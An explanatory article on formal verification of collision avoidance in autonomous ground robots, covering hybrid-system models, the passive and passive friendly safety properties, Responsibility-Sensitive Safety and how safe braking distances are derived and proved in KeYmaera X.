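# Formal verification of collision avoidance in autonomous ground robots

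## Collision avoidance and what a formal proof about it can establish

Collision avoidance is the part of a mobile robot's control software that keeps the robot from running into walls, furniture, people and other vehicles. Robot vacuum cleaners, warehouse carts and self-driving cars all need it. Engineers mostly test it by driving the robot around and watching for collisions. A smaller group of researchers has also used formal verification. They describe the robot and its surroundings mathematically, state a property that the description should have, and use a computer to prove that it does. For a wheeled robot, the property is usually some version of "it stops before it hits anything". The versions differ partly because a moving obstacle can also run into a robot that is standing still.

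### How a robot picks a speed and a curve

A wheeled robot repeats a short cycle many times a second. Sensors, often laser scanners, measure the distance to nearby objects. A program called the controller uses those distances to choose a command for the motors, brakes and steering, which the robot follows until the next command arrives. In Autoware, an open-source software platform for self-driving vehicles, one step of the path-following controller lasts 0.03 seconds by default (Ishii, 2026, *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*). The delay that matters for safety can be longer than the controller's step, because the sensors and brakes take time too. Researchers write ε for the longest time that can pass before the controller can change its decision, and call it the reaction time. A robot moving at 2 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds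 covers 20 cm before a new decision has any effect.

In *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1997) describe one of the best-known methods for the deciding step, and much of the verification work on ground robots starts from it. They designed it for robots with synchro-drive, in which all the wheels steer together, but it also suits other drives. The controller searches among velocities rather than destinations. Each candidate combines a forward speed and a turning rate. A robot that holds both constant drives along a circular arc, so choosing a candidate means choosing a speed and a curve.

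The controller uses two tests to narrow down the candidate pairs of speed and turning rate. First, it keeps only the pairs the motors can reach in the next fraction of a second, which form a small "dynamic window" around the current pair. Second, it discards every pair with which the robot could not brake to a standstill before the nearest obstacle on the resulting arc. It then scores the remaining pairs. In the conference version, *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996), the score combines progress towards the goal, forward speed and the distance to the next obstacle on the curve. If no pair passes both tests, the robot stays on its previous curve, where it still has room to stop. Their robot RHINO drove safely this way at up to 95 cm/s in rooms with people.

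Only the stopping test prevents collisions. The score affects how well the robot drives, and it can be quite bad without causing a collision. In *An Integrated Approach to Goal-directed Obstacle Avoidance under Dynamic Constraints*, Stachniss and Burgard sent a robot down an office corridor and into a side room. Under the dynamic window approach, it went too fast to make the turn and had to stop and backtrack before entering, which took 48.5 seconds. With a planner that slowed down before the doorway, it took 34.5 seconds. Separating safety from scoring makes a proof easier. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) left out the scoring and set out to prove that every candidate that reaches the scoring step is safe, so the result holds for any scoring formula.

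The stopping test can account only for reported obstacles, so *A Hybrid Collision Avoidance Method For Mobile Robots* (Fox, Burgard and colleagues, 1998) later added a map of objects that the sensors cannot detect. As Mitsch and colleagues pointed out, the published formula also leaves out the reaction time. At 95 cm/s, a robot travels 9.5 cm in a tenth of a second, and an error of that size can go unnoticed through many successful runs. The formula also treats obstacles as stationary, although RHINO drove among moving people, and treats the robot's speed as constant between decisions, which is wrong whenever the robot accelerates.

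### Hybrid systems

A proof that a robot avoids collisions must cover both its program and its physics. The program might contain the rule "if an obstacle is closer than one metre, brake fully", and it may be easy to prove that the program always follows this rule. That does not prove the robot avoids collisions, because whether one metre is enough depends on the speed, the brakes and the reaction time, none of which is in the program. The equations of motion are also insufficient on their own. On a straight line, the robot's position p and speed v obey p′ = v and v′ = a, where the prime means rate of change and a is the acceleration. These equations hold both for a robot that accelerates into a wall and for one that stops in front of it, and which of these happens depends on which a the program selects and when.

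The proof has to cover both the robot's control program and its physical motion. In a hybrid system, a program makes decisions at separate moments, and physical motion continues between them. Mitsch and colleagues describe theirs in a notation called hybrid programs, typically written in the form (ctrl; plant)*. Here ctrl is one decision, such as setting the acceleration a to full braking, and plant lets the equations of motion run for at most time ε. The star repeats the pair any number of times.

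Hybrid programs are deliberately nondeterministic, which means they leave many values open. An obstacle may take any velocity up to a stated maximum, a position sensor may return any value within its error range, and the robot's controller may choose any acceleration that passes the safety test. A single theorem can therefore apply to a whole family of robots. If an engineer fits a more accurate sensor, the old proof still holds because it already covered that sensor's readings.

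Differential dynamic logic is used to state what such a program does. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α, so it can express that the robot never touches the obstacle. The formula ⟨α⟩φ means that at least one run leads to a state where φ is true, so it can express that the robot is able to reach the doorway. This second claim is a liveness property, meaning that something wanted can or will happen. A verifier needs both kinds of claim, because a robot that never moves is safe around stationary obstacles but never reaches the doorway.

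### Tests, simulations and proofs for one robot

A test team might send a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s down a corridor of boxes two hundred times and see no collision. Those runs test the real brakes, floor and scanner, including the scanner's blind spots, an advantage neither simulation nor proof can match. But they don't strictly establish what would happen if a box were ten centimetres further left, or if a door opened while the robot was doing 1.7 m/s. If the software changes, the team has to start again. Dijkstra made the general point in 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (quoted in Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*).

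Simulated runs take few resources, so the team can try a hundred thousand, including some that would be dangerous in a real corridor. But the simulator models the brakes and the floor with equations that somebody wrote, and the number of runs is still finite.

Mitsch and colleagues give the example of a robot's top speed V, which a test fixes at a value such as 2 m/s. A proof can leave V as a symbol and cover all speeds from 0 to V, for any V, at once. The theorem then covers every run of the model, usually infinitely many. A proof also requires a precise definition of collision before it begins. Testers can work with "the robot should not collide" and argue afterwards about whether a slow bump counts, but under a formula requiring the distance to stay above zero, it does.

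Neither a proof nor a simulation can show that its model is realistic. If a model assumes that the brakes slow the robot by at least 2 m/s every second, the robot might stop from top speed within a metre of where the brakes take hold. On a wet floor, the braking might be half as strong, and the robot would need two metres. The theorem would still be true, but the robot could hit an obstacle. A simulator with the same assumption would miss the problem, while an afternoon of driving on a wet floor would probably reveal it. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that their proof reduces the robot's safety to whether the model suits the robot and its environment, so the evidence they call "undeniable" is evidence about the model. This reduction is still useful because it replaces a general question about safety with a short list of things to measure, such as the weakest braking, the longest delay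 and the fastest obstacle.

### Theorem provers and model checkers

A theorem prover is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof and often finds many of the steps itself. In KeYmaera X, the prover for differential dynamic logic, a proof breaks a hybrid program into smaller pieces until only statements of real-number arithmetic remain, which a standard procedure can decide. Loops need an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves. If the invariant also rules out a collision, the robot is safe after any number of passes.

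Ishii illustrates the method with a small example. A particle starts at the point (1, 0) and circles the origin according to x′ = ux + y and y′ = −x + uy. A controller may keep resetting u to any number that is zero or negative. No number of simulations can show that the particle never leaves the disc of radius 1, because there are infinitely many ways to choose u. But the equations imply that x² + y², the squared distance from the origin, changes at the rate 2u(x² + y²), which is never positive because u is never positive. The distance cannot grow, so the particle stays in the disc on every run. Some runs bring the particle within ½ of the origin, but not all do, because a controller that always picks u = 0 keeps it circling at distance 1.

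Proofs about robots take more work, though perhaps less than expected. For stationary obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues wrote 12 lines of hints, which KeYmaera X expanded into 30,355 elementary steps in 89 seconds. The person's job is mostly to supply invariants. A more realistic model, which allowed for obstacles outside the robot's field of view, needed 173,989 steps and about 17 minutes of computing time.

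A model checker automatically explores all reachable states of a model, looking for one in which the property fails. It needs no hints about invariants. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) suggests that model checking is popular partly for this reason and partly because people with no training in formal methods can understand the idea of checking every state. However, each additional variable multiplies the number of states, so checking can require a lot of memory. One model of a domestic assistant robot in the survey needed about 10 gigabytes for each safety property. Position and speed are particularly difficult to model because they vary continuously, and researchers often replace the floor with a grid to make the set of positions finite. Model checking is therefore better suited to questions about a robot's modes,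 messages and timing than to questions about exact braking distances.

Most work on formally verifying autonomous robots uses model checking. Azaiez and colleagues reviewed 181 papers on autonomous robots from 2007 to 2024 and found that 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving. Only three described the robot itself in a dynamic logic. Machine-checked proofs about a robot's continuous motion are rare, and a few research groups produced much of this work.

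### The model, the code and the running robot

The meaning of "verified" collision avoidance depends on what the proof is about, which may be a model of the algorithm. The theorems of Mitsch and colleagues, which extend a 2013 analysis by Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, are of this kind. They are about a hybrid program of a few lines, and no robot executes it because it contains open choices and differential equations.

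A programmer who turns a correct algorithm into C code for a robot can still swap a sign or mix up units. In the German SAMS project, Täubig and colleagues (2012) used the theorem prover Isabelle to verify that a C program meets its specification, but they did not verify the robot's motion in the same way. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in the preprint of *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, observed that the argument about motion was done with pen and paper, and suggested that the two bodies of work together make a strong safety argument from concept to implementation. That seems a fair description of how the two could fit together, but the combination is weaker than a single proof. It holds only if the specification of the C program and the controller in the hybrid program permit the same decisions, and the preprint offers no machine-checked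 proof that they do.

A proof finished in advance cannot establish that a physical robot, with worn brakes or a dusty scanner, still performs as well as the model assumes. Mitsch and colleagues address this with a runtime monitor, which runs alongside the controller and compares each new set of measurements and commands with what the verified model allows. If they don't match, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping.

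Ishii dealt with all of these levels in one project on Autoware, which is used in practice. A model close to Autoware's control code contained trigonometric functions that made proofs in KeYmaera X difficult, so Ishii proved the properties for a simpler model. Ishii then ran the real control code with a simulated vehicle on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, recorded its signals, and checked to what extent they met the conditions that the proof assumes. The vehicle reached its target points to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. The theorem covers all runs of the simpler model, but the evidence that the code behaves like that model comes from testing it in simulation. The proved property was about following a planned path, and a different part of the software was responsible for keeping that path clear of obstacles.

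## Choosing the safety property

If a robot shares its floor with people and vehicles, the claim that it never collides with anything is almost always false. A forklift can run into a robot that is standing in a corner with its motors off, and nothing in the robot's software could prevent it. A sound prover cannot prove a false statement, so the verifier has to assume limits on what the obstacles can do or prove a weaker property.

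Some researchers guaranteed collision avoidance by assuming limits on the obstacles. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) reviews several such results. One guarantees collision-free motion if the robot's top speed is a certain multiple of the obstacles' top speed. Another does so if obstacles first appear beyond a distance that depends on their number, size and speed. Real sites rarely meet these conditions. For example, a delivery robot that drives at walking pace is not several times faster than the people around it. Bouraine and colleagues therefore choose a weaker safety property, as do Mitsch and colleagues.

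### Inevitable collision states

If a robot needs one metre to stop and a wall blocks the whole corridor 80 cm ahead, it will hit the wall whatever it does next. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable Collision States*, named this an inevitable collision state, meaning a state from which a collision eventually occurs no matter how the robot moves. A robot that always stays out of these states never collides.

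To recognise such a state, however, the robot would need to know how everything around it will move, in principle for ever. Bouraine and colleagues show what happens if the robot knows a person's position and top speed but not where the person is going. The person could be anywhere in a disc whose radius grows at that speed. Eventually the disc covers the whole building, so no path stays clear of it indefinitely. Every state then counts as forbidden, including standing still, and the test no longer helps the robot choose.

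Maček, Vasquez and colleagues (2009), in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*, avoided the problem by looking ahead only until the robot stops. They defined a state as passively safe if at least one braking manoeuvre brings the robot to rest without a collision. The disc then grows for perhaps a second instead of forever. Bouraine and colleagues, who defended this weaker goal with the motto "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing", later defined the opposite case. In a "braking inevitable collision state", every way of braking leads to a collision before the robot has stopped, and a passively safe robot stays out of all such states.

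Maček and colleagues also recognised that passive safety allows a robot to drive onto a railway track if it has time to stop before the train arrives, even though the train might be unable to avoid it. They therefore defined passive friendly safety, which extends the collision-free period by the longest time any moving object needs to brake. They worked on a self-driving car called SmartTer and reported results only from simulation, where their planner tried a finite sample of braking manoeuvres. Mitsch and colleagues expressed both properties in differential dynamic logic, proved them for their robot models, and added passive orientation safety.

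### The four properties in symbols

In the formulas below, p is the robot's position, s is its speed, and o is the position of an obstacle, so ‖p − o‖ is the distance between them. The obstacle's speed is v, and its maximum speed is V. The arrow means "if … then", ∨ means "or", and ∧ means "and".

| Property | Formula that must always hold | Duty of the robot | Assumptions about obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
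| Static safety | ‖p − o‖ > 0 | Never touch an obstacle | They never move (v = 0) |
| Passive safety | s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > 0 | Never touch an obstacle while moving | Speed at most V |
| Passive friendly safety | s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > V²/(2bₒ) + τV | While moving, leave each obstacle enough room to stop | Speed at most V, braking at least bₒ, reaction within time τ |
| Passive orientation safety | s ≠ 0 → (‖p − o‖ > 0 ∨ (Visible ≤ 0 ∧ −γ < β < γ)) | While moving, never touch an obstacle that was in view, and stay within the area in view | Speed at most V; hidden obstacles keep clear of the robot |

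The formula for passive safety is true whenever the robot's speed s is 0, whatever its distance from obstacles. A stationary robot therefore counts as safe even while something is hitting it, as Bouraine and colleagues note of their own definition.

Mitsch and colleagues proved two claims for passive friendly safety. The first is the formula in the table. The second is that once the robot has stopped and left the distance the formula requires, the obstacle has at least one way to stop without contact. The first claim lets the obstacle change speed and direction instantly, which is the hardest case for the robot. The same assumption would make the second claim trivial, because the obstacle could stop instantly. The second claim therefore assumes that the obstacle has a reaction time and limited brakes. It also assumes that the obstacle cannot steer, because a robot at an intersection shouldn't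 force other cars to change lanes. The robot must also leave the required distance at the start, even if it starts at rest.

The orientation formula needs three more symbols. γ is the angular width of the robot's field of view, β is the angle the robot has turned since it chose its current curve, and Visible is positive if the obstacle was in view when the robot chose that curve. The formula permits a moving robot to collide with an obstacle that was out of view, provided that the robot has stayed inside the area it could see. This is more lenient than passive safety, which can be too strict on a road. If another vehicle follows closely, a passively safe robot may have to stop, even though driving on would widen the gap.

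Passive friendly safety implies passive safety, which in turn implies passive orientation safety. Choosing passive orientation safety over passive safety therefore allows more collisions, but the robot has to stop less often.

### A delivery robot at a blind corner

Suppose a hospital delivery robot drives along a corridor towards a junction. A wall hides the side corridor, where a porter is pushing a loaded cart towards the same junction at 2 m/s. The porter takes up to one second to react and can slow the cart by 1 m/s every second. The cart covers up to 2 m before it begins to slow and another 2 m while it brakes, so it needs up to 4 m to stop.

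A proof of static safety guarantees only that the robot will not hit stationary obstacles such as walls. The proof assumes that obstacles never move, so it does not apply to a moving cart, and the robot could drive into one at full speed without contradicting the theorem.

With passive safety, the robot has to allow for carts it cannot see. Bouraine and colleagues treat every point on the edge of the visible area as an object that might move in any direction at top speed, since anything hidden has to cross that edge first. The robot slows down as it nears the corner, moves forward until it can see along the side corridor, finds the cart 1.5 m away and stops within a few centimetres. The cart hits it at 2 m/s before the porter has begun to brake, although the robot was passively safe throughout. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer (2013), in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic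 Ground Vehicles*, wrote that passive safety lets a robot "go kamikaze" in this way.

Passive friendly safety prevents this collision if the robot knows where the cart is, perhaps from a ceiling camera. The robot stops while the cart is still more than 4 m away, which leaves the porter room to stop on seeing it. Mitsch and colleagues point out that this works even for obstacles that come round corners without looking, as long as they try to stop once they see the robot. Without the camera, the robot must allow for a cart just behind the wall, so it would have to stay 4 m from the hidden area whenever it moved. In a corridor of ordinary width it would never get through the junction, so it would meet the safety property but fail any liveness property about deliveries. The camera does not help if the porter is distracted and takes two seconds to react instead of one, because the cart then covers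 the whole 4 m before it begins to slow.

Under passive orientation safety, the robot may enter the junction without creeping. If the cart was out of view when the robot chose its curve, the two may collide while both are moving, and the formula still holds. The model also describes the field of view only by its angle, as though the robot could see any distance within it. The condition for stopping in time therefore doesn't account for a wall that blocks the view at this corner, and an engineer would have to add a limit on range before relying on the proof here.

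### Blame

Mitsch and colleagues describe their properties as requiring that no collision happen "where the robot is to blame". The formulas contain only speeds, distances and angles, so a researcher judges blame when deciding which collisions a formula should permit.

*SafeGuardPF* (Rodrigues da Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2016) uses differential dynamic logic to verify a controller that steers by potential fields, in which obstacles act on the robot like repelling forces. The controller was run on a Pioneer P3-AT robot. The paper describes passive safety as a guarantee against collisions for which the robot is to blame, and explains this as a guarantee that collisions can occur only when the robot is at rest. These guarantees are different, because a robot that parks on a railway track is at rest when a train hits it, yet few people would hold the train responsible for the collision.

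Maček and colleagues criticised passive safety because it leaves most of the responsibility for avoiding collisions to others. In their 2013 paper, Mitsch and colleagues asked how much a robot must know about other vehicles' goals and limits to avoid being at fault in a collision. Passive safety requires only their top speed, while passive friendly safety also requires their weakest braking and slowest reaction. Passive friendly safety gives the robot more of the responsibility, but someone has to measure these two extra values, and the proof does not apply if either is too optimistic.

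Passive safety requires that a robot never collide while it is moving. If every moving object in a place meets this requirement, no collisions happen there. Bouraine and colleagues prove this for robots in a few lines, using the fact that any collision involves at least one moving party. This is a better argument for passive safety than the claim that a stationary robot is not at fault. The result is strong for a closed warehouse where every vehicle runs the same verified controller. It is much less useful in a hospital corridor, where porters may not move in a passively safe way. The argument that still applies there, from Mitsch and colleagues, is that a robot which has already stopped at least keeps the impact small. That is a good reason to require passive safety as a minimum, but it doesn't settle who caused the accident.

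### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Road traffic already has rules about who must give way and who must keep their distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to express some of them mathematically. Their proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or RSS, came from Mobileye, then a division of Intel. For two cars in one lane, it requires the rear car to keep at least this distance:

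d = ρvᵣ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, and a is its maximum acceleration. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers if it accelerates as hard as it can until it reacts. The third term is the distance it then needs to stop if it brakes at b_min, the weakest braking the rule permits. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance if it brakes as hard as possible. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Whenever the gap is too small, the rear car must make the "proper response", which here means braking at b_min or harder.

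RSS assumes more about other road users than passive safety does. A passively safe robot must allow for an obstacle coming straight at it at speed V, whereas an RSS car may assume that the car in front keeps going forwards and brakes no harder than b_max. The RSS car can therefore follow more closely. RSS resembles passive orientation safety on a lane, in that each driver is responsible for what is ahead.

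RSS also defines an agent as responsible for an accident if the agent did not make the proper response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that every collision has at least one responsible party unless vehicles are hidden, in which case there may be none. In their example, a red car hides a blue car from a yellow one. The red car fails to respond properly to the blue car, and then the yellow and blue cars collide. The yellow car was allowed to assume that the red car was behaving properly, and the red car did not hit either car.

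Delays make the definition harder to apply. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) restates it for cars whose information arrives late. To find the responsible car, one looks for a breach of the policy after a "blame time", but the blame time can differ between the two cars, and it is not obvious that every accident has one. The paper also proves that a car which follows the policy is never responsible, and notes that this should be obvious from the definition. The theorem adds little, because it follows from what the definition means by "responsible" and gives no independent reason to think a court or the public would agree.

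*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) explains that RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and that the boundary between them is a social choice that depends on what a particular society accepts. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logical foundations of RSS, proves safety as a theorem but offers only an informal argument about responsibility, because the principles of responsibility have no formal definition. It argues that such informal arguments are valuable for explaining a car's behaviour to the public and for deciding liability. This approach seems sensible, provided that nobody presents the informal argument as if it had the authority of a proof.

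### What the Isabelle formalisation of RSS found

The original safety argument was a pen-and-paper proof. Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff (2021), in *Modelling and Proving Safety in Autonomous Cars Scenarios in HOL-CSP*, rebuilt it in the theorem prover Isabelle for cars that drive forwards in a single lane, and found gaps. The original proof relied on the inference that if the rear car is behind at both the start and end of a reaction time ρ, the cars have not collided in between. Crisafulli and colleagues give two counterexamples to this step, one with the front car accelerating and one with both cars braking.

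Checking only the initial and final positions can miss a collision. Suppose the rear car approaches at 4 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car, 1 m ahead, accelerates from rest at 2 m/s². After two seconds, the rear car has stopped 2 m from where it began, and the front car is 3 m ahead of it. The rear car is behind the front car at both times, but the equations of motion have it reaching the front car after a third of a second and passing through it. The example refutes the argument that checking the two endpoints is enough, but not the RSS rule itself, which would not have allowed a 1 m gap at those speeds.

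Crisafulli and colleagues trace the errors mostly to an unstated assumption that the relevant quantities change linearly during the reaction time. They also find that the original did not adequately treat the moment when the rear car stops. Their repair separates the reaction time from the proof's time step. They show that the cars remain safe after a step of any length up to a limit shorter than ρ, which rules out collisions partway through a step. With this change, they prove that two cars following RSS in one lane do not collide, and extend the result to any number of cars. The proofs took about three person-months and led to a new driving strategy that is safe with a smaller gap.

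The rule therefore holds for one lane, but its published proof was flawed. Crisafulli and colleagues question the claim that RSS also handles curved streets and obstacles, because at 133 km/h it requires a gap of nearly 60 m even with a reaction time of only 0.1 seconds. Repairing the proof would not resolve these doubts. The team did not formalise responsibility.

### Questions to ask about a site

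The choice of property depends on the place as much as on the robot, and one route may need different properties along different stretches.

- Does anything else move there? If a locked gate keeps everyone out while the robot runs, static safety is enough, and the gate becomes part of the evidence.
- Can the robot detect everything that could reach it before it stops? With an all-round scanner on an open floor it usually can, and passive safety is a reasonable minimum. At blind corners, the robot has to treat the edge of its view as a moving obstacle or get information from somewhere else, such as a fixed camera.
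- If the scanner covers only the front, what keeps others away from the sides and back? Marked lanes or one-way aisles can justify passive orientation safety. Mitsch and colleagues warn that two robots with narrow forward views can collide where their paths cross.
- Are there places where the robot must not stop? Rail crossings and junctions with heavy carts call for passive friendly safety. Someone then has to find out how badly the worst cart brakes and how slowly its driver reacts.
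- How bad is the worst collision that the property still permits? If a cart that hits a stopped robot could crush a person between them, passive safety is not enough at that spot, even if everyone agrees that the porter was at fault.

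## Modelling the robot and proving a safe distance

How much room a robot needs before it may speed up depends on the chosen safety property. In 2017, Mitsch and colleagues gave a formula for this distance under each of the four properties and proved in KeYmaera X that a robot obeying the formula has the property. School physics is enough to derive the formulas for a robot moving in a straight line. The proofs take more work because they also cover curved paths and obstacles that can move in any way.

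### The robot's motion

The model shrinks the robot to a single point p and enlarges every obstacle by the robot's shape to compensate. The robot only drives forwards, along circular arcs. Cars can drive this way, and so can robots that steer by turning their left and right wheels at different speeds, so the results apply to most wheeled robots. Four equations describe the motion:

p′ = sd,  s′ = a,  d′ = ωd⊥,  ω′ = a/r

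Here s is the speed, a the acceleration, ω the turning rate and r the radius of the curve. The heading d is a unit vector, and d⊥ is d rotated by a quarter turn. In the first three equations, the robot moves along its heading at speed s, its speed changes at rate a, and its heading turns at rate ω. In the fourth, ω changes with the speed so that s = rω, which means a robot that speeds up also turns faster and stays on its circle.

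Mitsch and colleagues describe the heading by the two coordinates of d, which stand in for the cosine and sine of the angle that a textbook would usually use. The third equation makes these coordinates change as the cosine and sine would, so the functions themselves never appear in the proof. The model avoids sines and cosines because proofs in KeYmaera X end with statements that a procedure has to settle, and arithmetic with these functions is undecidable, which means that no procedure can settle every statement in it.

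The main theorems leave out spinning on the spot and driving in a perfectly straight line. Separate proofs in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, cover spinning. For straight driving, the model uses a curve of very large radius, on the grounds that a real robot drifts and keeps correcting its course.

Five constants bound the motion of the robot and the obstacles: the robot's maximum acceleration A, its guaranteed braking deceleration b, its maximum turning rate Ω, the obstacles' maximum speed V, and the reaction time ε. They stay symbolic in the proofs, so the theorems hold for any values. In the model, the brakes reach full strength as soon as the controller applies them, so an engineer who leaves brake lag out of ε will calculate too short a safe distance.

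### The controller's three options

At each decision, the controller takes one of three options. In the notation of hybrid programs, := assigns a value to a variable and := ∗ assigns an arbitrary one. A question mark introduces a test, and any run that fails the test is discarded.

- Brake: a := −b
- Stay stopped: ?(s = 0); a := 0; ω := 0
- Accelerate on a new curve, if that is safe: a := A; ω := ∗; ?(−Ω ≤ ω ≤ Ω); r := ∗; o := (∗, ∗); ?(curve ∧ safe)

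In the third option, the controller picks any turning rate within the robot's limits and any radius. The condition "curve" checks that the two fit the current speed, and the condition "safe" checks the distance to the obstacle. Braking requires neither check, so it is always allowed. If no new curve meets both conditions, the robot brakes along its present curve, which met them when the controller chose it.

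The step o := (∗, ∗) puts the obstacle at an arbitrary point on the floor. A real controller would search the scanner's readings for the nearest obstacle. The model can omit this search because the theorem covers all runs, including those where the chosen obstacle is the nearest one.

Moving obstacles have their own one-line controller, v := (∗, ∗); ?(‖v‖ ≤ V). At each decision, an obstacle can take any velocity with speed up to V, so it can instantly reverse direction at full speed. A proof that holds for such an obstacle also holds for one that can't reverse so abruptly, such as a porter pushing a cart.

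The robot then moves according to the equations of motion until the next decision, which must come within time ε. Without this limit, the controller might never run again and no distance would be safe. The model also keeps the speed from falling below zero, because braking stops a robot but does not make it reverse.

### The distance to a stationary obstacle

Suppose the robot is heading straight for a wall at speed s, and the controller checks whether it can safely accelerate. In the worst case, the robot accelerates at A for the whole reaction time and only then brakes. The wall must therefore be farther away than the distance the robot covers while accelerating plus the distance it then needs to stop.

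1. Even if it braked at once, it would take s/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of s/2. That is a distance of s²/2b.
2. During the reaction time, it covers εs at its present speed, plus Aε²/2 because it is speeding up.
3. It is then faster than before by Aε. Braking off this extra speed takes another Aε/b seconds, at an average speed of s + Aε/2, so the robot covers a further (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εs).

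The bracket in the third item is the distance from the second, so the total is

s²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εs)

A robot moving at 1 m/s that can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s² needs 0.50 m to stop once it starts braking. If it accelerates during a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, it travels about 0.05 m before braking, and the speed it gains adds about another 0.05 m to its braking distance. It may therefore accelerate only if the wall is more than about 0.60 m away.

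The dynamic window approach, as Fox and colleagues published it in 1997, uses only the first item. A robot may choose a speed s if s²/2b is no more than the distance to the obstacle, with a similar condition on the turning rate. For this robot, the rule allows 1 m/s at 0.50 m. Ögren and Leonard (2003), in *A Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, called the approach "safe by construction", which is true only if the robot reacts instantly. If the robot holds 1 m/s for 0.05 seconds before braking, it reaches the wall at about 0.3 m/s. With a total delay of half a second, it would reach the wall at full speed just as its brakes took hold. The proved distance for that delay is 1.75 m, three and a half times what the 1997 rule requires.

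### Moving obstacles

An obstacle can keep approaching until the robot has stopped. The robot spends ε seconds reacting and (s + Aε)/b seconds braking, so the obstacle covers up to V(ε + (s + Aε)/b). In the example, the robot takes 1.10 seconds to stop, and an obstacle moving at up to 1 m/s covers up to 1.10 m in that time. Adding the 0.60 m that the robot travels while stopping gives 1.70 m for passive safety.

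Passive friendly safety also requires enough room for the obstacle to stop, which adds τV + V²/(2bₒ) to the safe distance. For V = 1 m/s, an obstacle reaction time τ of 0.5 seconds and obstacle braking bₒ of 1 m/s², this adds one metre.

For passive orientation safety, the robot keeps the passive distance from obstacles in view, and must also be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose the curve. If the scanner covers an angle γ, half on each side of the heading, a robot on a circle of radius |r| reaches the edge of that area after turning through γ. It has then travelled an arc of length γ|r|, which must exceed the static distance. At 1 m/s with a 90° scanner, a curve of radius 1 m gives the example robot 1.57 m of visible arc, well over the static distance. A curve of radius 0.3 m gives only 0.47 m, which is too short, so the robot is not allowed to take it.

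| Property | Required distance | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | s²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εs) | 0.60 m |
| Passive safety | s²/2b + Vs/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V)) | 1.70 m |
| Passive friendly safety | the passive distance + V²/2bₒ + τV | 2.70 m |
| Passive orientation safety | the passive distance to obstacles in view, and the static distance along the curve to the edge of the view | 1.70 m and 0.60 m |

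The appendix to the 2017 article lists distances for several robots, including this one. Its static table rounds 0.6025 m up to 0.61 m. Its passive table also gives 0.61 m, but the formula gives 1.70 m. The other four passive entries also repeat the static ones. A robot that relied on the printed passive distance could still be moving when it hit an approaching person. An engineer should calculate the distance from the formula, because KeYmaera X checked the formula but not the table.

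The appendix also solves the formulas for the robot's top speed at a given distance. When the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, the example robot may drive at up to 1.48 m/s if nothing else moves, but only 0.77 m/s if obstacles can approach at 1 m/s. At 0.25 m, as in a doorway, the limits are 0.61 m/s and 0.12 m/s. Passive safety therefore slows the robot considerably indoors, and much of the slowdown comes from assuming that anything nearby, including a door frame, might move towards the robot at V.

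### How the proof works

The derivation above is about a straight line and a single decision. Theorem 1, for static safety, covers every curve and any number of decisions:

(s = 0 ∧ ‖p − o‖ > 0 ∧ r ≠ 0 ∧ ‖d‖ = 1) → [model] ‖p − o‖ > 0

In words, if the robot starts at rest and is not touching the obstacle, then after every run of the model the robot is still not touching the obstacle. The other two starting conditions require only that the radius is not zero and the heading has length 1.

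There are too many possible runs to check one at a time, so the proof uses a loop invariant. For static safety, the invariant is ‖p − o‖ > s²/2b, which means the robot could still stop in time if it braked now. KeYmaera X has to prove three facts about it. First, the invariant holds at the start, because the robot is at rest and s²/2b is zero. Second, it rules out a collision, because a distance greater than s²/2b is greater than zero. Most of the work goes into proving the third fact, that the invariant still holds after one decision and up to ε seconds of motion.

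KeYmaera X splits this third fact into a case for each of the controller's options. If the robot brakes for t seconds, it covers st − bt²/2 and its stopping distance shrinks by the same amount, so a robot that had enough room before still has enough. If it stays stopped, nothing changes. If it accelerates, the "safe" test has just confirmed that it has room to do so for the reaction time and then brake.

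Mitsch and colleagues point out that the invariant for static safety is the same condition as the 1997 rule. The rule is therefore correct as a test of whether a robot can still avoid a collision by braking immediately. It is the wrong test for choosing a new speed, because once the robot has chosen, it cannot brake until the reaction time is over. Between 0.50 m and 0.60 m from the wall, the example robot is safe only if it brakes immediately.

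The proof needs the differential equations when the robot drives along a curve. Calculating exactly where the robot ends up on an arc would bring back sines and cosines, so the proof encloses the robot in a square instead. After t seconds, the robot has driven st + at²/2 along its path, where s is its starting speed. Whatever the curve, it cannot have moved further than this in the x or y direction, so it must be inside a square that extends that far on each side of its starting point.

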